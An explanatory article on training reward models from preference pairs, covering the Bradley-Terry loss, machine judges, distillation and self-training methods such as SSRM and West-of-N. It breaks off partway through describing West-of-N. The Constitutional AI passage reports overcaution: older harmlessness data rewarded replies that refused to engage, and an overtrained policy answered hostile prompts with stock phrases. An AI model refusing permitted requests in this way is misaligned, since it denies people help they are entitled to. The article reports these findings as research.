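# Augmenting preference datasets with synthetic labels for training reward models

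## How a reward model learns from preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers use these numbers to train language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each of which is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Marking pairs by hand takes time and money, so since about 2022 researchers have also used synthetic labels, which a machine assigns or which follow from how the pair was made. Augmentation means adding pairs with synthetic labels to an existing preference dataset.

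### Why developers want a score

Most readers can say which of two stories is more engaging, though few could write down a rule for it, and no program can check it the way a program can check a sum or test code. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used human comparisons to train an assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Workers who wanted help chose the more helpful and honest reply, while workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model under training, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses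 more likely.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two other uses of the score. Some teams keep only high-scoring responses as training text, and others use the score to choose which of several finished responses to show the user.

### From choices to numbers

Developers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, the score, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The training data contain only choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects two scores with a choice between them.

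The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. Reward models take the exponential of the score as the strength. For responses A and B with scores a and b:

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

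Training looks for scores that make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the pairwise logistic loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability:

loss = −ln P(chosen beats rejected) = ln(1 + exp(−margin))

The margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

If the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected response scores 0.4, the margin is 0.8, the formula gives the chosen response a 0.69 probability of winning, and the loss is 0.37. If training widens the margin to 3, the loss drops to about 0.05. If the annotator had swapped the two labels by mistake, the original margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The wrong label would also have a stronger effect on the scores, because the loss would change at a rate of 0.69 per unit of margin, compared with 0.31 under the right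 label. Mistaken labels therefore affect the scores most on pairs that the model had already ranked correctly.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same 0.69. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the loss doesn't directly tie the scale for one prompt to the scale for another. It also doesn't account for how strongly the annotator felt. Many annotators mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but the usual practice is to reduce this to chosen and rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep the strength of preference by adding a term to the loss that required a larger score difference when the preference was stronger. According to Lambert, Meta dropped this term in Llama 3 after seeing the gains shrink at larger scale.

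### Pointwise and pairwise models

The model just described is pointwise, meaning that it scores one response at a time, even though it is trained on pairs. A pairwise model takes two responses together and predicts which is better. A judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to compare responses, often works this way.

Comparing responses side by side makes it easier to choose between similar ones. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a project that builds Chinese preference data, had language models grade responses one at a time, but similar responses often received identical grades, so the project switched to comparisons. Comparisons introduce other errors. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes judges whose verdict depends on which response comes first, and circular verdicts that prefer A to B, B to C and C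 to A.

Reinforcement learning normally needs a pointwise reward model, because the common algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), require one score for each response the policy writes. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any constant added to every score for that prompt, which suits a reward model trained on preference pairs because it has learned only the differences between scores.

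Scoring responses separately also takes less computation than comparing every pair. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, contrasts G separate scores for a group of G candidates with G(G−1)/2 comparisons. For 16 responses, that is 16 scores or 120 comparisons, and 240 if each pair runs in both orders to cancel position effects. *IRPM* (2026) describes two methods that need fewer comparisons. One runs a knockout tournament, which takes roughly n log n comparisons for n responses, and the other compares each response with a single reference. Both make a response's reward depend partly on which responses it is compared with. A common approach is therefore to use a pairwise judge to supply labels and train a pointwise reward model on them.

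### What human labels cost and how far they agree

To compare human and synthetic data at equal budgets, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates the price of a human preference pair. It divides a crowdworker bill of at least $60,000 from a 2022 project by the number of samples, which gives $1.30 to $1.55, and uses $1.30. Its synthetic pairs cost one to two cents each, including writing the conversation and both responses and labelling them. Lambert's figures are of similar magnitude, at about $1 or more for a human preference, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and under a cent for a machine-generated one.

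The $1.30 figure is probably low for serious work, because it covers only annotators' labour and comes from general crowdwork. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people label every sample, and the vendors recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and working programmers for code. More than 6,400 annotators worked on the 40,476 samples. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as a smaller one, and warns buyers to expect to throw away a good share of the early batches.

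Money is more of a constraint because a single label often does not settle which response is better. Banerjee and colleagues had two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, compare the same 50 pairs of responses for each of two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons, while random choices would agree about 50% of the time. With samples that small, each figure could be off by more than ten points. Larger checks found similar rates. Bai and colleagues reported 63% agreement in 2022, and three doctoral students working for Jin and colleagues agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of 300 pairs.

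Wang and colleagues report a much higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they computed it after keeping only the three closest annotations for each sample and dropping samples where even those three differed widely, so it is weak evidence of how often people agree on a new pair.

People sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments, so some of the disagreement doesn't come from differences in taste between people. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The task was narrow (how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user), and answers would probably be steadier on questions of fact. Still, trained annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025),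 a family of reward models, also repeatedly encountered pairs too ambiguous or dependent on context to choose between confidently.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out as more pairs are added, but a labeling model's systematic errors recur in every batch. Much of the disagreement among the four views on augmentation is about how well this rule holds.

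### Five stages of augmentation

Most augmentation pipelines have the same five stages: collecting prompts, sampling responses, ranking or labeling them, selecting pairs, and training a reward model, called the student, on those pairs. For example, a pipeline might start with the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape."

Prompts can come from records of real users, as they did for Wang and colleagues, or from a language model. Jin and colleagues gave a model a list of 724 university subjects and asked it for questions on each, so the prompts covered fields that the model would otherwise have covered too little.

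Next, one or more language models answer it. Suppose that four responses come back:

- A says, in plain words, that the Sun lights half of the Moon and that we see that half from a changing angle.
- B says the same in terms that only an astronomer would enjoy.
- C is warm, vivid and wrong, and blames the Earth's shadow.
- D is correct but stops after one short sentence.

Lambert recommends building preference pairs from on-policy responses, which are sampled from the policy that the reward model will later help to train or from a closely related model. Models differ in writing style, and a reward model scores responses more reliably when their style resembles its training data.

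The third stage ranks the responses. A judge can compare them two at a time, or a ranking step can order all four at once. Banerjee and colleagues asked their judge about each pair 32 times, shuffled the order of presentation and took the majority verdict. A careful labeller would rank the four responses A, D, B, C, but a careless one might put C near the top because it reads well.

Four ranked responses form six possible pairs, and dataset builders choose which to keep. Comparing A with C teaches the reward model an obvious lesson about accuracy if the label is right, while the choice between D and B is close to a matter of taste. UltraFeedback and the datasets derived from it pair the best response with a random worse one. OpenAI's InstructGPT team used every pair, but put all the pairs from one prompt into a single training batch, because the reward model overfit when such similar pairs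 were spread through the data. Selection can also happen before labelling. Jin and colleagues collected 65 responses per prompt, which would have required 2,080 comparisons, so they grouped the responses by similarity and kept one from each of five groups, leaving ten comparisons.

The last step is to train the reward model on the pairwise logistic loss, usually with a single pass through the data to limit overfitting. If the labels came from another model, this amounts to distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's judgments. The student can also be trained on the teacher's scores or probabilities, which indicate the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

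The four views differ at different points in this chain. One view is that language models can label pairs in place of people. A model judge then carries out the third stage, and no person reads the Moon responses. Another view is that ranking and self-training can extend a small human-labelled set. The human-labelled pairs train an initial model, which then ranks responses to new prompts. These rankings provide pseudo-labels for another round of training. Pseudo-labels are synthetic labels from a model that learned from the same human data.

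Others would rather not judge finished responses at all. They create pairs whose order is known in advance, which moves the work to the second stage. For example, a developer asks one model for a good explanation of the Moon's phases, then for a version that wrongly attributes them to the Earth's shadow, so the label is known before anyone reads the text. Those who think people must guide the machine labels put human effort into the third and fourth stages, where people write the criteria, check a portion of the verdicts and handle the cases that machines get wrong.

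A team can use all four. It could start from human pairs, let a judge label most of the new ones, write pairs for errors it already knows about, and send the remaining uncertain pairs to people. According to Zhong and colleagues, the first system to use AI feedback, in 2022, already mixed machine and human labels, training its reward model on the former for harmlessness and the latter for helpfulness.

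### How to tell whether a reward model is good

The easiest measure to compute is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs that the reward model orders as the labels do. If each annotator independently picks the truly better response with the same probability on every pair, 80% agreement between two annotators implies that each is right about 89% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 76%. Even a flawless reward model would score no higher than that against one annotator's labels. Accuracy also depends on the kind of pair tested. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, it fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers swapped some words in the responses for random ones.

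A benchmark score is usually the same measure on a public test set, so teams can compare models. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, covers chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the best models exceeded 95% on it, and Wang and colleagues argued that it was no longer informative, partly because it contained accidental clues to the correct answers. In the maths portion, the chosen answers used one format and the rejected answers another. In a chat portion, GPT-4 had decided some of the correct labels, which favours any reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences. This second flaw matters for augmentation because a model's biases can enter both the training labels and the test. Wang and colleagues' own model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor.

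Best-of-N tests are closer to actual use than pairwise accuracy is. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the tester checks the quality of the highest-scoring one, against a known answer where there is one. A reward model that orders most pairs correctly can still fail this test, since a single bad response with an inflated score can be selected.

The most direct measure of a reward model is the quality of a policy trained with it. A team compares the policy's responses with those of a reference, commonly by win rate, the share of comparisons that the policy wins. This takes a full training run for every reward model, and the result depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward model's scores. A language model often judges the comparisons, for the same reason that one produced the labels. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on pairs may not track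 either best-of-N results or reinforcement learning results, so a gain on measures that don't require training a policy is weaker evidence than a better policy.

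## The view that language models can label pairs in place of people

The case for this view starts with the unreliability of human labels. If two annotators agree on only 60% to 80% of pairs, a language model only has to match a person's choice about as often as a second person would. A team can then label as many pairs as it likes for a few cents each, using the same instructions throughout. Machine labels should also improve as language models do, whereas crowdworkers' labels aren't expected to improve. In the best evidence for this view, Google researchers trained policies on human and on machine labels for the same pairs, and human raters liked the results about equally on two of three tasks.

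### From Constitutional AI to UltraFeedback

Bai and colleagues took the first step in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which combined human labels for helpfulness with machine labels for harmlessness. For each machine label, a language model picked between two possible replies to a conversation based on a written principle, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair, because a reward model trained on the mixture behaved more reliably than one trained on a single principle. They trained the reward model on 182,831 machine comparisons and 135,296 human ones.

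Crowdworkers found the resulting policy much more harmless than policies trained on human labels alone, and nearly as helpful. Part of its lead in harmlessness probably came from a change in instructions. The workers who labelled the older harmlessness data had often rewarded replies that refused to engage, but the researchers told the workers who compared the finished policies to prefer replies that explained the problem. The human-labelled policy was therefore judged by a different standard from the one it had been trained on. After too much training, the machine-labelled policy answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

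Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF uses AI feedback instead.) They took existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries, helpful replies and harmless replies, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, then used each to train a policy from the same small model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Three new human raters judged each set of responses.

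| Measure | Machine labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: win rate over the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies: win rate over the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies: share rated harmless (starting model 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, summaries | 74.2% | 79.3% |
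| Reward model accuracy on human labels, helpful replies | 67.8% | 76.0% |
| Reward model accuracy on human labels, harmless replies | 69.7% | 72.1% |

In direct comparisons, the machine-labelled policy won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies, neither of which differs reliably from an even split. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and raters tend to favour length, but the length adjustment cut both policies' win rates by the same amount, so it did not change how they compared. The reward models trained on machine labels were less accurate on all three tasks, by up to eight points. However, the test pairs came from the same annotation projects as the human training labels, which gave the human-labelled models an advantage on the test that did not help the policies.

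The labelling model was far larger than the policy, so the result could have come from a strong model teaching a weak one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summary experiment with Extra-Small as the labeller, and the policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time. They also trained a reward model on machine and human labels together. The resulting policy won 71% of comparisons with the starting model, against 74% for human labels alone in the same experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. Machine labels could replace the human ones here, but adding them brought no gain. The researchers suggested trying many more machine labels, which they hadn't done. They also said that carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

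In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to general chat. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each prompt contained all four responses and described what each score meant, and GPT-4 gave reasons for its scores. The scores yielded 340,025 preference pairs.

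A reward model trained only on these pairs matched human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled test sets. Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised the average to 71.0%. Accuracy rose by 4.3 to 7.2 points on the three test sets that came from the same sources as the added data, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on the fourth, WebGPT, which had no counterpart in the training data. This suggests that the human pairs mostly taught the reward model patterns specific to their own datasets.

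GPT-4 also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. On 400 pairs where ties were allowed and guessing would match 33% of the time, GPT-4 agreed with individual annotators 59.7% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 55% to 58% of the time. However, similar averages can hide large differences between prompt sets. When Cui and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people judge a policy trained with their reward model, the overall win rates were close, at 67.3% and 64.3%, but GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the human one on one of the three prompt sets and 15 points higher on another.

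### How a judge labels a pair

The procedure has changed little since Constitutional AI. The researcher gives a language model a description of the task, the conversation and two responses, and asks which response is better, 1 or 2. The label can be either the model's written answer or the probabilities it gave to 1 and 2.

Lee and colleagues measured how often a judge's choice matched the human label under different prompts, and found that wording made a modest difference. On summaries, detailed criteria and a request to explain before answering raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. Worked examples usually didn't help, and eight of them lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Even the small gain seems to have been useful, since raters preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time, though only two policies were compared. The choice of judge mattered more. Agreement was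 62.7% for the smallest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the middle one and 78.0% for the largest. These figures count only pairs on which the human annotator was confident, so the 78% probably overstates how well the judge does relative to people, who agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time on the same dataset.

The judge then labels the pair again with the responses swapped. Without this step, many labels would reflect the order of presentation. The smallest PaLM 2 model picked the same position both times on 56% of pairs, and the largest did so on 18%. In those cases, the largest model usually picked the first response, and the two smaller models usually picked the second. Averaging the scores from both orders removes much of this bias. If a judge gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first, each response gets 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the average of 0.5 correctly indicates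 no preference.

Some teams also repeat the question many times, as Banerjee and colleagues did with their 32 votes per pair. Repetition averages out variation between runs but not systematic errors, and it can reduce agreement with human labels. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 explanations per pair and averaged the verdicts, agreement fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a low sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random each word choice is) and to 72.8% at a high one. Lee and colleagues suspected that the randomness needed to vary the explanations also made them worse.

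The last choice is between hard and soft labels. A hard label records only the winner. A soft label keeps the judge's probability. Take responses A and D to the Moon prompt, the plain explanation and the correct but very short one. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The average is 0.7, and the loss weighs both outcomes accordingly:

loss = −0.7 ln P(A beats D) − 0.3 ln P(D beats A)

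The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is P(A beats D) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the reward model gives A a 0.7 chance of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, where the loss is 0.61. At a margin of 3, the loss would be 0.95. With a hard label for A, the loss at that margin would be only 0.05, and training would still increase the margin. Soft labels therefore keep the reward model from assigning extreme probabilities to pairs that the judge rated as close.

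Using a judge's probabilities as soft labels works only if they are calibrated, so that the judge is right about 70% of the time when it gives 0.7, for example. *Constitutional AI* reports that its model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. The probabilities became useless once the model reasoned aloud, because its explanation usually named a winner and the final probability then landed close to 0 or 1. The paper's crude remedy was to clamp every probability to between 0.4 and 0.6, which worked better than clamping to between 0.2 and 0.8. A target of 0.6 corresponds to a reward margin of only 0.41, so these labels conveyed which response was better but almost nothing about how much better it was.

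### Distilling a judge into a reward model

A language model that judges responses well could score them directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues also tried this, asking PaLM 2 Extra-Small to rate each response from 1 to 10 and using the probability-weighted average rating as the reward. Raters preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the same model's labels. Distillation therefore loses some information, although Lee and colleagues thought that part of the gap arose because the reward model had been trained on the starting policy's responses and grew less reliable as the policy changed. Direct scoring takes more compute, because the judge has to process every response the policy writes during training. With distillation, the judge labels a fixed set of pairs once, and a small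 reward model then scores the policy's responses.

A label that records only the winner gives the student little to learn from. Take A, the plain explanation of the Moon's phases, and C, the vivid one that attributes them to the Earth's shadow. The label shows that A is better, but not how much better, what is wrong with C or how C could be fixed. The two responses also differ in tone, length and vocabulary, and the student has to learn from thousands of such pairs which differences matter.

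Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RM-Distiller*, tried to get more out of the teacher model. The student was a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and the teachers were GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-14B. They took 10,000 instructions, generated responses with four other models, drew two for each instruction, and had the teacher score both from 1 to 10. This produced an ordinary machine-labelled dataset, to which they made three additions.

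The first was a set of refined pairs. The teacher wrote its own answer to the instruction, explained why the rejected response fell short of it, and corrected the rejected response with as few changes as possible. In one example, a user asks how to get the last element of a Python list called L. The rejected response recommends L[0], the corrected one recommends L[-1], and every other word is the same. A student that learns from such a pair can't rely on length or style to tell the two responses apart. For the Moon prompt, the equivalent would be to keep C warm and vivid and replace only the reference to the Earth's shadow.

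Margin guidance replaced the pairwise logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = (student's margin − teacher's margin)²

If the teacher scores the two responses 8 and 3, the target is 5, and student margins of 2 and 8 both give a loss of 9. When scoring refined pairs, the teacher often gave the two nearly identical responses the same score. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt that included the teacher's score for the rejected response and its own correction, and asked it to score the new version. This raised the student's average on RewardBench from 75.8% to 78.7%. The prompt strongly implies that the correction helped, so the teacher's scores may overstate how much the response improved. The researchers also discarded corrections that raised the score too little, and a threshold of three points gave the best results.

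Generative regularization was meant to preserve the student's general language ability. Reward models are normally built without the part of the network that predicts the next word. Zhou and colleagues kept it and continued to train it on the teacher's answers, alongside the scoring task. With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the student also learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). They had to omit this matching when GPT-4o was the teacher, because it doesn't give outsiders the full set of probabilities.

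They then added the components one at a time. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on two separate benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

| Training | RewardBench, GPT-4o teacher | RewardBench, Qwen3 teacher | RM-Bench, GPT-4o teacher | RM-Bench, Qwen3 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner labels only | 70.3 | 71.8 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| With margin guidance | 72.7 | 75.7 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
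| With refined pairs as well | 76.8 | 78.7 | 58.8 | 61.5 |
| With generative regularization as well | 79.5 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |

Every step helped with both teachers. How much each step helped is less certain, because the researchers tested only one order and because the refinement step also enlarged the training set by adding refined pairs to the original ones. Soft labels alone, computed from the teacher's scores, did little better than winner labels, at 71.6% and 72.5% on RewardBench. This is likely in part because the formula for soft labels turns a three-point gap into a probability of 0.95, which is close to a hard label.

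In the hard portion of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more impressive style. The student trained on GPT-4o's winner labels got 13.6% of these pairs right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to reward style. The full method reached 32.2%, still below chance. GPT-4o itself got 48.2% when used directly as a judge, so much of the failure arose in distillation, and the three additions corrected only part of it.

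Policies also improved, but by less. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with three reinforcement learning algorithms on two sets of prompts. In all six cases, the policy trained with the full method beat the one trained on winner labels, by 1.9 to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that corrects for response length. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge, so some of the gain could reflect its biases. In a separate test on customer service, five human experts rated responses from 1 to 5, averaging 3.5 for the full method and 3.4 for winner labels.

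### Learning from a teacher's token probabilities

A better judge would improve every label it produces. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked on generative reward models, which are judges that write a critique of two responses before naming the better one. Researchers usually train these judges by reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects, with a reward when the final verdict is correct. Every word of the critique then gets the same credit, including faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. Subjects also interfere with one another. In one experiment, training on maths lowered a judge's accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%, and its accuracy on maths later fell from 96.4% to 92.6% as the researchers added code and safety to the training.

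Their alternative has two stages. They first trained three specialist teachers, one each for maths, code and safety, on a total of about 74,000 labelled pairs. A single student then wrote its own judgments on the same pairs, and the specialist for the subject computed how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The training signal for a token is:

signal = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

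If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is −1.4, and the token becomes less likely. The student gets guidance on every step of its reasoning, including its own mistakes, which might never appear in a teacher's polished critiques. At this stage, the preference labels reach the student only through the teachers.

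Su and colleagues improved this method in two ways. Critiques of maths answers are long and accounted for 63% of all tokens, against 15% for safety, so they rescaled the signals to give each subject equal weight. Without the rescaling, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, while maths hardly changed. They also gave each teacher, but not the student, a list of criteria for its subject, such as checking for both harmful help and needless refusals. This raised average accuracy by 1.7 points and lengthened the student's judgments from about 3,500 to 4,400 tokens.

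A student built on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 75.4% across 16 benchmark subsets, compared with 71.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data. With a DeepSeek model as the base, the student averaged 76.1% and ordinary training 72.7%. The specialist teachers, each tested on its own subject, averaged 77.4% with Qwen and 75.1% with DeepSeek, so the student scored below its teachers with Qwen and above them with DeepSeek. The largest single gain over ordinary training was 13 points on the maths part of JudgeBench, which amounts to 12 questions out of 90. Outside the three subjects the results were mixed, with gains on some writing tasks and a loss of nearly three points on another. A judge that writes thousands of tokens for each comparison would also take a lot of compute to run throughout a policy's training, so it is better suited to labelling pairs in advance.

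### How open recipes label their data

Machine labelling is now routine in openly documented training recipes, but many teams use the labels for direct preference optimization (DPO). This method skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs, making the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese and English models, describes a typical case. The team sampled four responses to each prompt from the model it was about to train and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score them from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. It paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, and kept the pair only if the better response scored above 6 and at least two points higher than the other. Safety prompts had their own scale and thresholds. About 150,000 pairs remained for each of two models.

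*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports a similar procedure with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge and cites a lack of resources as the reason for collecting no human labels. People still shaped both datasets through the rules they applied alongside the judge. The Japanese team dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to avoid teaching the model that longer is better. The Cantonese team required the chosen response to have the longer final answer. For writing tasks, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring responses with the developers' own reward model.

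The developers of Tülu 3, an influential open recipe from 2024, had GPT-4o score responses from a pool of models. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) puts the cost at about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts. Relying on one judge has side effects. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that training on the resulting preference pairs moved the model's choice of brands about eight points towards GPT-4o's. The developers of its successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), used no judge for the reasoning model. They used 200,000 answers from a large model as chosen and answers from a much smaller one as rejected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the data for the version without long reasoning combined 125,000 pairs of that kind, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. The Olmo developers found that the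 two main kinds of pair brought complementary gains.

These recipes are good evidence that machine labels can train a policy directly, but weaker evidence that a reward model can be trained without human labels. NVIDIA does train separate reward models, and it has kept using human labels for them. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), two human-labelled datasets supplied about 50,000 of the reward model's 82,000 pairs, and the team generated others. It asked a stronger model for bad responses and a weaker one for good responses, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to recognise the stronger model's writing. The generative reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) was trained on the human comparisons that Wang and colleagues collected, votes by users of a public chat site, and a synthetic safety set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) followed that recipe with a judge built on a 235-billion-parameter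 Qwen model. The judge compared every pair of responses that the policy wrote to a prompt, so the policy's rewards came entirely from a model that had learned from human labels.

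## The view that ranking and self-training can extend a small human-labelled set

NVIDIA's judge learned from human comparisons and then ranked responses that no person had compared. Self-training adds such rankings to the reward model's own training data. A reward model trained on a modest human set gets only about 70% of new pairs right, but it can still be a useful labeller if it labels only the pairs it is likely to get right. It should make most of its mistakes on responses of similar quality and few on responses that are far apart in quality. New responses are easy to generate, so self-training can discard the doubtful pairs and keep the rest.

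The resulting labels extend the original labellers' preferences instead of adding those of GPT-4 or another outside judge. The labelled responses can also come from the policy itself, whereas many human datasets compare responses from other models.

### Plain self-training

Self-training dates from the 1960s. In its simplest form, a developer trains a teacher model on the human-labelled pairs, samples two responses from the policy for each new prompt, and labels the one the teacher ranks higher as chosen. The developer then trains a student model on the human-labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs together.

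Self-training adds little by itself. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns from soft labels, its probabilities already equal their targets, so its scores don't change. Hard labels do change the scores, but only by strengthening the teacher's existing preferences. Even a well-calibrated teacher that gives response A a 0.6 chance of beating response D will be wrong on about 40% of such pairs. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) tried plain self-training in *West-of-N*, and it slightly lowered accuracy on human-labelled pairs.

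Keeping only confident pairs removes many of the wrong labels. The teacher already ranks these pairs correctly, but the student can probably still learn from them because they cover prompts and kinds of response that the human set lacked. For example, the teacher may confidently reject a response because it is off topic. If the response also contains invented citations, which were rare in the human set, the student can learn to penalise those too, given enough such pairs. In the same way, it can learn to penalise a harmless feature that happens to occur in bad responses.

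### Semi-supervised reward modeling

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, built a method called SSRM around a confidence threshold. Their main models were pairwise. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled pairs.
2. Label every unlabelled pair with this model, and keep a pair only if the preferred response gets a probability of at least 0.8.
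3. Train again on the labelled pairs and the kept pairs, starting from the original language model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new model, for three rounds in all.

Each round replaces all the earlier pseudo-labels, so a later model can correct or drop an early mistake.

To test the method, the researchers merged eight public datasets into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. Llama-3-8B started with 43,750 labels (one in 16), and the smaller Gemma-2B started with 175,000 (one in four). The accuracies below are averages on RewardBench.

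| Training data | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Share pseudo-labelled | Gemma-2B accuracy | Share pseudo-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs only | 68.8% | 0% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 54% | 55.3% | 44% |
| Round 2 | 82.8% | 85% | 62.2% | 57% |
| Round 3 | 84.2% | 88% | 62.5% | 57% |
| All pairs with their true labels | 86.2% | 0% | 65.8% | 0% |

Self-training closed most of the gap to the fully labelled model in both cases. In a control run without self-training, Llama-3-8B reached 83.7% with a quarter of the labels, so three rounds of self-training had roughly the same effect as 131,000 extra labels. At $1.30 each, human labels would have cost about $170,000. The control also shows where self-training stops being useful. He et al. expected little further gain from starting with a quarter of the labels, so they started Llama-3-8B with a sixteenth.

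The conditions were favourable because the unlabelled pairs came from the same eight datasets as the labelled ones, so the teacher was labelling data similar to what it was trained on. Some of the original labels were also not human, since the datasets included UltraFeedback.

The threshold works as intended only if the model's probabilities are reliable. Gemma-2B was mostly underconfident before self-training, but after three rounds its probabilities more closely matched its accuracy. The researchers still warn that a model that starts with too few labels can produce poor pseudo-labels and pass its errors on to later rounds.

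Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, obtained a similar result with three models on four datasets. They started from 15% of the labels and at first kept only pairs in which the model rated one response as probably good and the other as probably bad. In later rounds they could switch to pairs whose ratings differed by a wide margin. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points and ended 0.3 points below that of models trained on every label, though it was higher than theirs in five of the 12 cases. The gains were much smaller on questions from Stack Overflow, a programming site, where training on 15% of the labels already gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of them.

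They also offer a proof that accuracy improves or holds steady over the rounds, but it assumes only that confident predictions are right more than half the time. This assumption is too weak, because labels that are 55% correct are unlikely to improve a model that is 70% accurate. In their experiments, the second round helped least and lowered accuracy in one case.

### The West-of-N algorithm

A threshold takes pairs as they come and throws many away. West-of-N instead looks for a pair that is easy to label. It samples many responses to one prompt and keeps the best and the worst, hence the name. Pace and colleagues proceed as follows:

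1. Train a pairwise teacher on the human preference pairs. They chose a pairwise model because it labels more accurately than a pointwise one trained on the same data.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample N responses from the policy. They used N = 64 in most experiments.
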